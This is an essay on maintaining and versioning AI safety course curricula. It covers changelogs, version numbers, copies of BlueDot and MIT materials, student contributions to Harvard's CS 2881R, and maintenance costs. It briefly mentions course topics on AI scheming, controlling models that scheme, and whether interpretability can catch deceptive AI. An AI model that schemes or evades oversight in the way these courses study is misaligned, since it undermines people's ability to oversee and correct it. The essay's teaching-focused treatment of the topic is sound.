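The post is less useful to someone with a copy of the March plan, who would know to add a session but would have to compare all the other readings to find the unlisted replacements. Staff also expected to keep updating the course from week to week, so that comparison could soon be out of date. The post also listed plans alongside finished changes. For example, templates for project write-ups were only likely at that point. BlueDot later provided them, but a reader in June could not know whether to look for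 them. A changelog is clearer if it includes only finished changes.

Old versions need to be kept and clearly marked as out of date. Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* opens with the word "ARCHIVED", a warning that this copy is obsolete, and a link to the 2023 curriculum. Nobody updated the text below the warning, which still invites applications for a round starting in February 2023 and describes Ngo as the current maintainer. A reader who follows a link to the middle of this long document could miss the warning. A short reminder at the start of each week's section would prevent that.

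On the page for its 2023 alignment course, BlueDot Impact strongly recommends the 2024 course and advises people to follow the old one only if they were already partway through. This notice is better because readers can tell from it whether they need to act. BlueDot also put the year in the titles of two units, "Introduction to Machine Learning (23)" and "Governance (Alignment 23)", so people who arrive from a search engine can see that the units are old.

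Both notices are now out of date, however. The first sends readers to the 2023 course and the second sends them on to the 2024 course, which BlueDot has since stopped running. A maintainer can avoid this problem by linking every old version to a page that always lists the current courses, with a second link to the next version for readers interested in the history.

MIT AI Alignment, a student group, keeps its past curricula online, as Harvard does with the 2025 schedule for CS 2881R. The group's summer 2026 curriculum links to the spring one, so anyone can compare them. Seven of the nine units, counting the self-paced introduction, have the same title and description in both terms, and one differs only in its title. In the remaining unit, on interpretability and evaluations, the spring description included tests of what models can do and tend to do, as well as alignment audits. The summer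 description replaces these with evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and natural language autoencoders, which researchers use to put a model's internal states into words.

The learning objectives in MAIA's *Week 6*, the full page for the summer unit, still include distinguishing capability tests from propensity tests and alignment audits. This suggests that the group had not stopped teaching the older subjects, though a reader could easily conclude that it had. An archive preserves the evidence, but readers have to compare the versions themselves and guess at the reasons for the changes. A two-line note from the organisers would have explained what changed and why.

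Steven Byrnes's *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) is a series of 15 posts about hypothetical AI that would learn and think on similar principles to the human brain. He has revised it periodically since then and keeps a changelog at the bottom of each post. When he made a large round of edits about 18 months after the previous one, he also listed the main changes in one place, organized by post.

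Byrnes gives reasons for many of the highlights. Readers had struggled to follow a simplified model in post 5, so he added a three-part introduction to it. He had talked to people who thought interpretability would be enough to make brain-like AI safe, so he added a reply in post 2. He also noted that the abstract had not changed. Readers of an earlier version can go straight to the new parts, and anyone who wants the small corrections can look under each post. A course team could do the same, with highlights for facilitators and the full log for people who maintain copies.

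| Record | What changed | When | Why | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Casebook's history | Titles of added items | Exact date | No | No |
| BlueDot Impact's June 2024 post | Main changes only | By round | Yes | No |
| Notice on Ngo's curriculum | No | Year of the successor | No | Everyone should switch |
| Notice on BlueDot Impact's 2023 course | No | Year of the successor | No | Everyone should switch except people partway through |
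| MIT AI Alignment's archive | Only by comparing terms | By term | No | No |
| Byrnes's *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* | Highlights and a full log | Under each post | Often | Readers decide for themselves |

### Whether a maintained textbook has versions

A textbook that changes after publication needs versions even more than a reading list does, because people cite it. Several university courses and bootcamps use the online textbook *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024). Its contents page has a suggested citation with the year 2024, but no version number or changelog.

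Two students could cite the same chapter and year but have read quite different arguments, because the text can change within a year. In its funding application on Manifund, a platform where charitable projects raise money, the *AI Safety Atlas* team warned that its updates would go well beyond simple edits. For example, the chapter on generalisation drew mainly on a few papers from two organisations, and the team wanted to rebuild it around a much wider literature.

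In an earlier application on Manifund, the team linked to previous versions of its chapters as well as the current draft. It has since built a system that turns openly edited source files into the website and a printable document. If those files are in a repository, labelling a version before each large update would take a few minutes.

A version label is of little use if nobody can get the version it refers to. *Version History* (2026), from an open textbook outside AI safety, has a table of the number, date and details of each change. But the textbook's downloadable files always reflect the latest version, so a reader who needs the first edition depends on somebody having saved a copy. The numbering is also inconsistent. According to the table's introduction, each set of edits will raise the number by 1.00, but the second row is numbered 1.01.

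### A numbering scheme for a curriculum

Software developers often label each version with three numbers separated by dots, a convention called semantic versioning. They raise the first number when a change will break programs that rely on the old version, the second when they add features without breaking anything, and the third when they fix bugs. When one number goes up, those after it return to zero, so adding a feature to version 2.3.1 would make it 2.4.0.

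Some authors already number versions of text this way. According to the AI Governance Handbook's *Changelog* (2026), the first number goes up for major restructuring, the second for new chapters, and the third for typos and citations. Version 2.0.0, from 11 May 2026, was the handbook's first major rewrite, which updated the regulatory material and added three chapters.

A course needs slightly different rules, because people work through it in order and prepare for each session. Inserting a chapter in a handbook bothers nobody, but inserting a unit in a course moves every later session. The following scheme is an adaptation of software version numbers, not an established standard:

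| Number | Raise it when the team | Advice for a group in the middle of a round |
|---|---|---|
| First | Changes the aims of the course or the order of its units | Finish on the old version |
| Second | Replaces a core reading or an exercise | Keep the old item and switch next round |
| Third | Corrects a link, a reading time or a mistake | Take the correction now |

The second number differs most from its software counterpart. A programmer can normally accept a new feature without trouble, but a new core reading will disrupt a group that has already prepared the old one.

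Under these rules, BlueDot's June 2024 changes would have raised the first number, because the new session pushed back the later ones. MIT's renamed unit would have raised only the third. A rewritten discussion question counts as a correction if participants can still use the answers they prepared. Otherwise, it counts as a replaced exercise. A new optional reading can also count as a correction. In doubtful cases, it is safer to raise the higher number, because a missing warning can spoil a session, which is worse than the minute lost to an unnecessary one.

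A course needs a changelog as well as version numbers. Fixing a wrong sign in an exercise solution changes only the third number, but a facilitator who taught that solution yesterday has to tell the participants. The date should always appear next to the version number, because the number alone doesn't show how old a version is. A team that edits its course every day could save up small corrections and release them once a week.

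A sample entry, for an invented course, might look like this:

```
2.4.0 (12 October 2026)

In week 3, "Attacks on AI agents" (2026, 30 minutes) replaces "Attacks on chatbots" (2023, 25 minutes) as core reading 2. Exercise 1 now refers to the new text.

Why: current models resist most of the attacks in the old text.

What to do
  In the middle of a round: stay on 2.3.1.
  Starting a round: use 2.4.0 and allow 5 more minutes.
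  Local copy: change the reading and the exercise together.
```

Without the last line, someone might copy the new reading and leave the old exercise in place. The old title lets facilitators recognise the item they have been using, even if they never knew its version number.

### Fixing the version a group uses

Suppose that a study group starts on 5 October with version 2.3.1. It wants the plan to stay the same until the round ends, whatever the maintainers do in the meantime. If the curriculum is in a Git repository and the maintainers have labelled their versions, the group needs two commands:

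```
git fetch --tags
git switch -c autumn-2026 v2.3.1
```

The first downloads the labels, and the second starts a new branch called "autumn-2026" from the labelled version. When version 2.4.0 comes out a week later, the group's branch still has the old reading and the old exercise.

The group will still want corrections. If the maintainers fix a broken link after 12 October, they will call the result 2.4.1, which also contains the new reading, so the group shouldn't switch to it. Instead, the group can use Git's cherry-pick command to copy just the commit that fixed the link. This works well only if the maintainers made the correction in a separate commit.

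A group without Git can save a copy of the session plans on the first day and write the version and date at the top. It should put the same information on its course page: "We are using version 2.3.1, dated 28 September 2026, with the changes listed below." New facilitators can then find the right plan, and participants who compare notes with friends in other groups will know why their readings differ.

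The readings that a course plan links to can change even if the plan stays the same. Byrnes edits the posts in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* at the same address, so two groups that read post 10 a year apart may read different arguments. He also offers the series as a 225-page PDF for people who want to print or cite it. The preprint server that hosts the PDF includes the version in the identifier, which makes the PDF the better choice for a group that needs a stable text. For ordinary web pages, organisers can link to a dated copy in a public web archive.

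A revision date inside the text also helps. One site still has an older copy of the first post, *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, with the line "Last revised: July 2024" at the top. The date was copied along with the post, so readers can see that later revisions are missing.

### Moving to a new address

BlueDot Impact merged its separate websites for AI Safety Fundamentals and Biosecurity Fundamentals into one. Staff had been repeating the same technical changes on several sites, and many participants took courses in both subjects. BlueDot assured past participants that they would keep their certificates and their access to the materials and community, and that they would be able to see all their courses in one profile.

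The announcement was for participants and did not mention outside groups whose reading lists linked to the old sites. One such list, *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025), links to one of the old addresses for a core reading on safety standards. Such a link works only while someone keeps paying for the old address and forwarding its visitors.

Each old page should forward to the matching new page. If every old link leads to the new home page, a participant with 20 minutes to prepare has to search for the reading and may pick the wrong version. A maintainer can collect the old addresses before the move and run a program afterwards to check that each one leads to a page with the right title. ARENA avoided the problem by leaving its old pages up.

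Renaming a course causes lasting trouble because other people's directories keep the old name. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports student and local groups, has a resource page for organisers that still lists two courses under the name AGI Safety Fundamentals. The page is dated 4 October 2023, which gives organisers a reason to check whether the courses still exist. A maintainer who renames a course could search for pages like this and write to their owners. Keeping "formerly AGI Safety Fundamentals" on the new site for a few years would also help.

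### What BlueDot allows other groups to do

In February 2026, Landes set out BlueDot's terms for independent groups. They can start a course without asking permission, and can share and adapt the reading lists, exercises, sample answers and discussion documents. They must credit BlueDot Impact, make clear that they are running the course themselves, and accept the materials without any guarantee that they are correct.

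Most of Landes's examples are about names. A student society may advertise a course "based on" AGI Strategy, but may not announce a round of "the BlueDot AGI Strategy course". It may issue certificates for its own course, but not for BlueDot's. A group that wants official status needs an experienced leader, and its participants must apply to BlueDot in the usual way.

BlueDot cannot give permission for everything on its reading lists, because other people wrote most of the readings. A group that wants to copy or translate a reading may have to ask its author, but can avoid this by linking to the reading instead.

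BlueDot asks groups to report afterwards how many people finished and what went wrong. It does not ask them to name the version they used or to keep their copies up to date, though both would be reasonable requests. Adding a version and date would barely lengthen the credit line, and if a group reported that week 4 confused everyone, BlueDot would know which version of week 4 the group had used.

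### Copying, linking and rewriting

TAISI, a group in Toronto, describes its fellowship readings as "(almost) a copy" of BlueDot's alignment course, reproduced for ease of access, and states that BlueDot does not run the fellowship. This is honest and gives proper credit, but it leaves out which version TAISI copied and how its readings differ from the original.

The contents of the Toronto page partly show which version it copied. Week 5 covers robustness, unlearning and control, a session BlueDot first taught in June 2024, so the copy cannot come from the March plan. The copy has eight weeks, while BlueDot's current technical course has six units. A newcomer who finds the page today could easily mistake it for BlueDot's current view of the subject.

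AI Safety Montréal mostly links to BlueDot's course materials instead of copying them. Its course in November and December 2026 has its own dates, room and facilitator, but each session heading links to BlueDot's live page for that unit, so participants get BlueDot's corrections without any work by the organisers. The group meets for three hours instead of BlueDot's two, and can hold the discussion in French while the readings stay in English.

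But AI Safety Montréal also lists core readings under each heading. If BlueDot replaces a reading on 10 December, participants preparing for 14 December will find two different lists and may not know which to follow. The organisers could fix this by adding a sentence on which list to follow and when they copied theirs.

MIT's student group began by adapting Ngo's curriculum and now writes its own plan. *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups* describes how the Harvard and MIT groups turned the curriculum into eight two-hour meetings, with all the reading done during the meetings. They refined a rough first version with participants' feedback and a lot of help from Ngo. The revised version then went onto the original course's website, where any other group could use it.

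MIT's current reading group still sets no work between meetings, but its content is no longer a copy. The interpretability week has its own overview, learning objectives and reading lists, with several items from 2025 and 2026. The week ends with an essay by Neel Nanda, who argues that interpretability will never reliably catch deceptive AI and should be one safeguard among several. The organisers now have to keep all this up to date themselves, without the benefit of BlueDot's corrections.

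### How copies fall behind

Changes to a syllabus reach a group that links to its live pages, as Montréal does, but Toronto's copy changes only when somebody in Toronto edits it. In an early funding application on Manifund, the one that linked to old chapters, the AI Safety Atlas team was more optimistic. They argued that most AI safety courses used BlueDot's syllabus as their core, so any upgrade to it would also reach those courses. Their example was MIT, where the organisers now choose their own readings.

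Copies don't fall behind evenly. The *Spring 2025* curriculum, by a group that does not give its name, contains whole sentences from Ngo's document, and even the same start and end times for a lecture video. The organisers had clearly worked on it. They added a week on AI control, for example, which Ngo's version did not have. The remaining faults are mostly in places that an organiser might not think to check:

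- The introduction refers readers to a "Learn More" section at the end, which no longer exists.
- A paper on testing whether models can carry out tasks alone is a core reading in both week 7 and week 8, with 10 minutes for it in one and 25 in the other.
- Most of the optional readings for the control week are about interpretability or attacks on models, and were probably left over from an earlier topic.
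- A note under one core reading in week 7 explains that the organisers are still deciding which sections to set.

All four would be quick to fix. An organiser could find them by reading the document from start to finish, as a participant would, but people seldom do this when they are replacing one week at a time.

It can also be hard to tell which version a group copied. "Based on Ngo's curriculum" could refer to the archived document or to a different version in the forum post *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*. The forum post lists four core readings for the first week and allows 15 minutes for an essay by Rich Sutton, while the archived document lists five and allows 5 minutes for the same essay.

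Groups sometimes copy from other copies. BASIS, a student group, adopted its policy syllabus from Harvard's student group and then added material. If the Harvard organisers replace a reading because it is wrong, BASIS will not find out unless somebody tells it or checks the Harvard syllabus again. Credit can also get lost. The Centre for Effective Altruism's page attributes the in-person version to AGI Safety Fundamentals and does not mention the students who made it.

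Maintainers don't know everyone who uses their materials. The Atlas team didn't know that groups in Germany and Russia were using its drafts until their organisers sent thanks. Putting the version, the date and a link to the changelog at the top of every document is therefore more reliable than writing to users. People who copy the document will usually copy those lines too, and a later organiser can follow the link.

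Even an up-to-date copy may not match what participants read. AI Safety UCI (2026), a student group at the University of California, Irvine, warns people who miss a meeting that the published materials only roughly match those it uses in sessions. A rough match is good enough for catching up, but a group that wants to compare results between rounds should also note which readings it skipped or swapped.

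### Merging later changes into a copy

To update a local copy, an organiser needs three documents: the version the group originally copied, the group's present version, and the latest version of the original. For each item, there are four possibilities:

| Since the copy | What to do |
|---|---|
| Neither side changed the item | Leave it |
| Only the original course changed it | Take the new item |
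| Only the local group changed it | Keep the local item |
| Both changed it | Read both and decide |

If Toronto's list has one reading and BlueDot's has another in the same place, the organiser needs the version Toronto originally copied to tell which group made the change. BlueDot may have replaced the old reading because it was wrong, or Toronto may have chosen a different one to suit local participants. An organiser who guesses may restore an error or discard a deliberate choice. This is the main practical reason to record which version a group copied.

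Merging updates from the original curriculum into a local copy is often less work than it looks. In a curriculum of 80 readings and exercises, for example, the original team might replace 30 items in a year and the local group 16. If the two sets of changes are unrelated, both will have replaced about 6 of the same items (16 × 30 ÷ 80). The organiser can take the other 24 new items from the original and keep the other 10 local ones without much thought, and only has to compare versions of those 6. The overlap may be larger in practice, because both teams are likely to replace whatever is most obviously out of date.

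Git can sort the changes because it keeps the version both copies started from. It applies changes made in only one copy and marks the places where both copies changed the same lines. But it only compares text. If the original team replaced a reading and the local group rewrote the discussion question about it in another file, Git will merge both changes without reporting a conflict, and the question will refer to a reading that is no longer there. Someone therefore still has to read each changed session from beginning to end.

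This method stops working when the first number in the version changes. After BlueDot rebuilt its course in 2025, a group using an eight-week copy of the old course had no sensible way to merge in the new six-unit one. A group in that position should either keep the old course, take over its maintenance and say so on its page, or start again from the new course and bring back any local changes that still make sense.

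### When a separate version is worth keeping

Some local changes are worth having. The Harvard and MIT groups found a format for students who would not read between meetings, and Montréal's organisers can hold a session in whichever language the group prefers. Neither change requires a different set of readings. A group can keep its timings, local examples and announcements in a separate document and leave the shared curriculum unchanged. Updates to the curriculum then rarely conflict with the group's own material.

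Changing the readings themselves takes more work, because the group has to reassess each one as the field develops. Student groups struggle to keep this up for long since their organisers graduate, so a rewritten curriculum that was excellent in its first year may be worse than an ordinary copy by its third.

Some groups still have good reason to choose their own readings. If every group used BlueDot's list, every newcomer would miss whatever BlueDot left out, as happened with agent foundations. A group that deliberately chooses different readings gives its participants another view of the field and gives BlueDot a list to compare with its own. But a copy that differs only because nobody has updated it gives participants older readings without offering another view.

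Most small groups should link to a maintained curriculum, or copy one version for a single round and take a fresh copy for the next. Rewriting makes sense for a group that has someone who knows the subject and a named successor for that person. It is still worth offering the best changes to the original team, as the Harvard and MIT students did with their in-person version. After Ngo's course published that version, other groups could use the format without maintaining their own copy.

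## Taking contributions from students and volunteers

When a student or volunteer offers to improve a curriculum, someone on the team has to check the work, which takes a minute for a fixed link but can take days for a new exercise set.

| Contribution | What somebody has to check | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Error report | Whether the fault is real, and whether it occurs elsewhere | Anyone on the team |
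| Suggested reading | Whether it teaches the point better than the current text, and what to remove | Whoever maintains that session |
| Lecture notes | Whether they match the lecture, and whether their conclusions follow | The lecturer or a teaching assistant |
| New exercise | Whether the instructions, tests and solution work for a newcomer | Someone who did not write it |
| Taking over a unit | Whether the new person makes good decisions over a whole round | The previous maintainer |

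Harvard's CS 2881R has had several of these kinds of help in only two rounds, much of it from its own students.

### Errors and suggested readings

The reader who found the dead link in Harvard's reading list made the problem easy to deal with by giving the missing article's author, title and year in a comment. The reader had also looked for it on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, and tagged someone who might know where it had gone. In the same thread, Barak said he might have "gone overboard" with AI tools while working on the course website. He did not say whether a tool had added the link. If one had, any other links it added would have needed testing too.

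A suggested reading takes longer to assess, because the maintainer has to read it and decide what it should replace. One reader of Ngo's second, more advanced curriculum made this easier by comparing two texts. The reader had found that people often struggled with the first but understood the second, which also covered newer work.

Most of the suggestions for CS 2881R were less specific. Barak's list of posts shows 23 comments on the public request for ideas by the end of October 2025. In the replies to *Call for suggestions*, people named more than 40 texts for a course with 13 sessions. Several had a personal interest in what they recommended. A Redwood Research employee proposed a large block on scheming and warned that working there had biased the list. Someone who taught AI safety in a philosophy department recommended eight papers on law and apologised that some were their own. An applicant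 to the course suggested four papers from their own research interests. People naturally suggest the work they know best, but not everyone will mention their connection to it. A maintainer can ask everyone who suggests a text whether they wrote it or work with the authors.

The table compares some of the suggestions with what Barak taught that autumn.

| Suggestion | The 2025 course |
|---|---|
| Scheming, and how to control models that scheme | A session on scheming with a guest from Redwood, but only one of the 11 recommended background texts among its listed readings |
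| *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves itself until it is superhuman, and a paper by the testing organisation METR on how long a task AI can complete | Both set as reading for the first lecture |
| The speed of AI takeoff, with work by Tom Davidson and the research groups Forethought and Epoch AI | All four required readings for the session on recursive self-improvement came from these sources |
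| Eight papers on law | None among the listed readings |
| Agent foundations | Barak declined |
| Debates about papers, as at Princeton | None on the schedule |

None of the three main programmes appears to publish how many suggestions it adopts, and this table is a poor substitute. The copy of Barak's schedule lists readings for only a few sessions, so he may have used more of the suggestions than the table shows. He may also have chosen some of the matching texts on his own. *AI 2027* was so widely discussed that year that he would probably have set it anyway.

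The refusal is the only decision Barak explained. A commenter had asked for at least an overview of agent foundations, including how an agent can reason about a smarter one. Barak replied that such questions were close to his background in computational complexity, but that he planned to keep the course "very empirical". A public answer like this takes two minutes to write and is worth posting, since the next person with the same idea can read it before proposing the idea again.

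The suggestion about debates shows why unused ideas are also worth keeping. The commenter thought debates had helped students engage more deeply with papers. Princeton's *COS 598A*, an advanced seminar on AI safety, bases 35% of the grade on debates and schedules two debate panels a week. After Harvard's first round, several students wanted more time to question the guests and challenge their claims. Barak could then have reread the old thread and found a tested format.

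Students can also improve a course without proposing changes. Before each lecture in Barak's course, students discussed the readings on Perusall, a website where a class can comment on a shared text. Barak read the comments to see what students found confusing or doubtful, and used this to prepare later lectures. Unlike a rating, a comment shows which paragraph confused the student. But not everyone left substantial comments, and one student told Harvard it was hard to know what staff expected of them on Perusall.

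These comments are also useful for next year, but only if the next instructor can find them. A teaching assistant could spend a few minutes each week, while the discussion is still fresh, adding the most common misunderstanding of each reading to its entry in the curriculum.

### Lecture notes written by students

In 2025, groups of students wrote up the lectures for LessWrong. The first write-up, by Chooi, Siwek and Wang, covers the readings, the lecture, a student experiment and objections that students raised to *AI 2027*. One student asked why chip export controls were not the scenario's top recommendation if an arms race caused so much of the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, answered that the United States would probably waste any lead it had over China. A later instructor would not learn from the reading list or the slides that students had asked this question.

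Going by the dates in Barak's list, students published their notes fairly quickly, taking four days for the 9 October lecture and nine for the 18 September one. By the end of October, they had published five sets of notes and three articles about experiments. There were no notes for 25 September, one of the lectures that changed most, when the exercise on model specifications overran and Barak had to rearrange the schedule. Students may have written them later.

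Publishing notes does not ensure that anyone reviews them. At the end of October, none of the eight student articles had any comments on LessWrong, though the newest was only three days old. Students also had to share a one-page proposal for their final projects with the whole class, but the head teaching assistant noticed that most did not seem to read each other's, and suggested requiring everyone to comment on one or two other projects. The same rule would work for lecture notes, with each group checking the previous week's set before writing its own.

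The first set contains a small mistake that such a check might have caught. In one experiment, Valerio Pepe trained a small language model on answers written by other models and by people, then scored how well aligned its answers were. The average score rose from 76.6 to 79.85. The confidence intervals, 74.0 to 79.2 and 77.7 to 82.0, overlapped by only 1.5 points, but Chooi and colleagues wrote that they "overlapped substantially". A standard test on these figures gives a p-value of about 0.06, assuming that the two sets of scores are independent. This narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05, so the experiment was inconclusive, but readers could easily think that it had found almost nothing.

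A reviewer might also have questioned another experiment, in which Pepe trained the same model on answers about bioethics and found that it scored better on environmental policy. The judge was another copy of the model, which may have given higher scores to answers in its own style. GPT-4o, a different and much stronger model, judged the experiment on everyday training data. A teaching assistant can usually find problems like these by recalculating one result and asking how the students measured it, without checking every sentence.

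The autumn 2026 class is writing notes again, but they now appear on Windows on Theory (2026), a blog where Barak also writes. The notes for lectures two to six each name between three and six authors. In 2025, LessWrong showed only one account for three of the five sets, although other authors may not have had accounts. A larger group can have one member do nothing but check the notes. Most of the new notes also give the date, speaker, course name and term at the top, so readers can tell which year they describe.

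A maintainer should correct notes that misreport a lecture but leave those that are only out of date. For example, according to the first set of notes from 2025, the leading models of "today" could handle tasks that take a person about an hour. This was a fair summary in September 2025, and it is still a fair record of what the class learned. It becomes an error only if someone copies it into a current reading.

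### Student experiments

Nearly every week in 2025, a group of about four students presented an experiment related to the lecture. Barak had worried that they would not have time to do anything worthwhile, but was pleasantly surprised. He particularly valued hearing about approaches that failed, which researchers usually leave out of their talks.

The head teaching assistant also liked the format, but thought it needed more structure than any other part of the course. The groups did a lot of work for a 15-minute talk that earned no credit and did not replace any other assignment. Staff told them little about what to aim for, which made the talks less useful for presenters and listeners.

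Some students were happy to do the work anyway. One told Harvard that the class should have had more chances to present, run experiments and write blog posts. But these students had competed for their places by replicating a published result. The head teaching assistant thought the whole course depended on students who wanted to learn and cared little about grades, and doubted it would have gone as well if it had been an undergraduate course. An instructor with a less selective class would probably struggle to find volunteers by week 5.

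The assistant suggested two rewards, extra credit and skipping the midterm. Skipping the midterm seems better, because extra credit would encourage students to take on more work without reducing their load. But staff would find an open-ended experiment harder to check than a reproduced result. They could make checking easier by asking every group for a single question, a comparison with an unmodified model, and a short account of what didn't work.

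The final projects can contribute to the curriculum more directly. Harvard has published 19 of them, and several test claims from recent papers. For example, one group repeated a study in which Anthropic planted a concept in a model's activations and asked the model to name it. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, named the concept correctly 20% of the time, but the result was fragile when the students changed the prompt. If the original study is on a reading list, a maintainer could put the student paper next to it, with a note that the students used a much smaller model. Participants would then see what happened when someone else tried the experiment.

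### How ARENA and BlueDot take contributions

ARENA has used two forms, one for people who want to suggest content and another for people who want to help build it. Keeping them separate is sensible because a suggestion can wait until the next revision, but someone about to spend a weekend on an exercise needs to know soon whether ARENA wants it.

McDougall's method for making exercises gives volunteers a model to follow, but someone else still has to try the exercises they write. The reviewer should start with an empty notebook and only the instructions that participants will see. An author who tests their own exercise already knows what each sentence is meant to say, so they will not notice when one is unclear. A proper review of an exercise set that takes participants one to two days takes at least as long.

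When ARENA first published the forms, it listed Chloe Li as the contact for prospective contributors. By 2026 the contact was James Hindmarch. Old invitations stay online for years, so it is safer to list an address that belongs to the role and forward it to whoever has the job.

BlueDot Impact relies more on people who already teach its courses. It hears from them through the facilitators' Slack channel and through reports it requests from independent groups. Facilitators are probably the best source of suggestions because they have watched a group use the material and can report, for example, that six of eight people misunderstood a diagram. Forum readers can usually only suggest a better article.

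BlueDot's public request for a better introduction to mechanistic interpretability was much narrower than Barak's, so staff could judge each offer against the article that participants had rated poorly. BlueDot ended up using its own introduction, which suggests that nobody offered anything better. A narrow request produces fewer proposals to review, but the team may have to write the text itself.

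### When there are too many proposals

Reviewing contributions can quickly take more time than a maintainer has. Suppose a maintainer has 10 hours a month for reviewing and typically receives 20 error reports that take 5 minutes each to review, 10 suggested readings that take an hour each, and two exercise sets that take 12 hours each. Reviewing everything would take nearly 36 hours, so the backlog would grow by about 26 hours every month.

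The maintainer could instead fix all the errors, spend 3 minutes on each suggested reading, and study only the three most promising, which takes a little over 5 hours. The remaining time is enough to review one exercise set every two and a half months, but people will offer five in that period. The maintainer has to turn down the other four, and it is much kinder to do so before anyone has written them. Contributors should therefore send a one-paragraph proposal first and start writing the exercises only after someone has agreed to review them.

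Accepting too many contributions can also spoil a course, even when each one is good. Different people in Barak's thread wanted him to spend a large share of the course on scheming, a good deal of time on takeoff speeds, and at least one lecture on causality in interpretability. Others wanted more about law or the hardest unsolved parts of alignment. He could not have covered all this in 13 weeks without rushing from one subject to the next.

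Barak had partly protected himself by stating his aims in the request. He wanted about 80% of the course to be technical, with research papers and practical projects, and he hoped to include lessons from fields such as aviation and drug safety. A maintainer can judge proposals against aims like these rather than by importance, since nearly every proposed subject is important.

It also helps to separate small decisions from large ones. The Carpentries, a nonprofit that teaches researchers to code and work with data, has volunteer maintainers for individual lessons and advisory committees for whole curricula. A team of three can do much the same by letting any member accept corrections while one lead maintainer decides on core readings and session order.

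### When too much depends on one person

A single lead maintainer keeps a course coherent, but may be hard to replace. Barak said in his request that he had never been able to teach from someone else's material. An instructor who took over CS 2881R might have the same difficulty with Barak's.

One person also seems to have done much of the practical work in 2025. A student wrote in Harvard's evaluation that one hardworking teaching fellow had devised the assignments while Barak and the other fellows were "rather tuned-out". Another comment credited one fellow with most of the work. The comments are anonymous and could both be from the same student, but the head teaching assistant's account also suggests that the work was concentrated. Most project groups chose to meet the assistant, who had to limit each meeting to 30 minutes.

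Barak lists seven teaching fellows for 2026, up from four. At least two of them, Natalia Siwek and Ege Çakar, took the course the year before. Çakar wrote the notes on adversarial robustness. A third fellow, Hugh Van Deventer, is very probably the "hughvd" who published an experiment on system prompts. Roy Rinberg, a fellow in 2025, also appears on the 2026 schedule for the session on 3 December.

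Barak has not said how he chose the new fellows. Still, students' notes and experiments are a good way to find future maintainers, because they let an instructor see how well a student explains a difficult idea and whether they finish on time. A former student could start by reviewing notes, then revise one session with help, and take over a unit the following year. The previous maintainer would then have a whole round to notice bad decisions before they affected the rest of the course.

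Ngo's curricula show what can happen without such a plan. He still maintained the introductory curriculum for the February 2023 round, when he was already working at OpenAI. He had also compiled the advanced curriculum and maintained it himself. It ran for nine weeks, with a choice of three tracks in weeks 6 and 7, and he was still revising it when he announced it. Even if each text needed only an occasional check, this was a lot for one person to maintain alongside a research job.

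BlueDot Impact's staff took over the introductory curriculum, but the advanced one has no obvious successor among BlueDot's 2026 courses. One of the advanced curriculum's three tracks covered agent foundations, so it contained much of what critics later wanted when they proposed a short optional course on the subject. It may have no successor because too few people were eligible, rather than because of Ngo's workload, since participants needed to have read the introductory curriculum and taken courses in deep learning and reinforcement learning. But the advanced curriculum depended on Ngo's spare time, while the introductory course was run by an organisation with paid staff and a reason to keep it going.

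Volunteers eventually leave, and students leave on a predictable date. A team can ask each maintainer to commit to one year and list the end date next to their name, which makes leaving normal and gives everyone time to find a replacement. It should also have a second person complete and publish one full revision while the usual maintainer is away. The team can then write down anything that person had to ask the maintainer for, such as a password or an explanation.

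## What maintenance costs and who pays

A good handover plan makes maintainers easier to replace, but they still have to be paid or volunteer their time. BlueDot's funding totals, ARENA's grants and impact reports, and the Harvard staff's account of their course all combine teaching and maintenance costs, so a team that needs a figure for maintenance alone has to estimate it from the tasks involved.

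### Where the hours go

| Task | What takes the time | What makes it much more expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Finding new work | Following research, asking facilitators and experts | A topic with no good introduction |
| Judging it | Reading the candidates and deciding what participants need | Experts who disagree |
| Rewriting | Changing questions, explanations and code | Having to write the text from scratch |
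| Testing | Running the code, watching a newcomer try the exercise | A new software library or a withdrawn model |
| Updating facilitators' materials | Session plans, sample answers, the changelog | A change in the middle of a round |
| Running the website | Links, hosting, saved answers | Copying each change to several sites |

According to Jones, developing the curriculum took BlueDot staff longer than any other manual task in the March 2024 round. The other tasks included reading over a thousand applications, answering about 550 emails and Slack messages, and personally handling 15% of the 1,052 requests to switch cohorts. Jones doesn't say how many hours any of these tasks took.

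Jones guessed that work on the curriculum would take 70–80% less time in the next round, partly because five of the eight learning sessions would stay mostly the same. If every session takes equally long, not changing those five would save about 63%. The rest of the saving would have to come from Jones knowing the field and its literature better. BlueDot lost that knowledge when Jones left, eventually joining Anthropic to work on safety.

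Even if the guess was right, three more rounds in a year, each at 20–30% of the original effort, would add up to 60–90% of the work of developing the course. A funder who pays for a new course and assumes the upkeep will be trivial could be badly wrong.

Teaching costs grow with the number of participants, but most maintenance costs do not. A course that adds eight people needs another facilitator but can use the same reading list. ARENA has defended its bootcamp as cost-effective partly because it pays only for participants' travel and accommodation. Counting only those expenses is a reasonable way to estimate the cost of one more participant, but it leaves out the work of maintaining the exercises, which ARENA has to do whether 10 people come or 30.

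The costs of running bootcamps and maintaining exercises partly overlap, because each bootcamp also tests the material. O'Rourke and McDougall considered in-person teaching one of the most effective ways to get rapid feedback on it. If ARENA stopped running bootcamps and only maintained its exercises, it would save most of its money but would have to find testers elsewhere.

Testing alone can take a lot of time. In *New ARENA material*, McDougall promises tested notebooks, but working through all eight new sets as a participant would take 64 to 128 hours, assuming eight-hour days. Running the finished solutions is much quicker and finds most broken code, but it doesn't show whether a newcomer can still follow the instructions.

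### What the published budgets cover

BlueDot Impact has a team of 20 and plans to grow to 50 within 12 months. Seven work in its courses team, including a course systems engineer, a biosecurity specialist and two people for the technical AI safety course. Someone in another team has "curriculum" in their job title. The rest include people who award grants, recruit talent or run in-person programmes. BlueDot has given away $12.6 million in grants, so its total funding of $71 million is a poor measure of what it spends on courses.

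The older total of $35 million, still on BlueDot Impact's summary page, seems to date from 2025. In a job advert from around that time, BlueDot said that all $35 million came from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and that $25 million of it had arrived in July 2025. BlueDot then had four full-time staff. If both totals are right, it has raised about $36 million since. Its *Work with us* page describes an intermediate stage, when BlueDot had just raised the $25 million and was still aiming for a team of 20.

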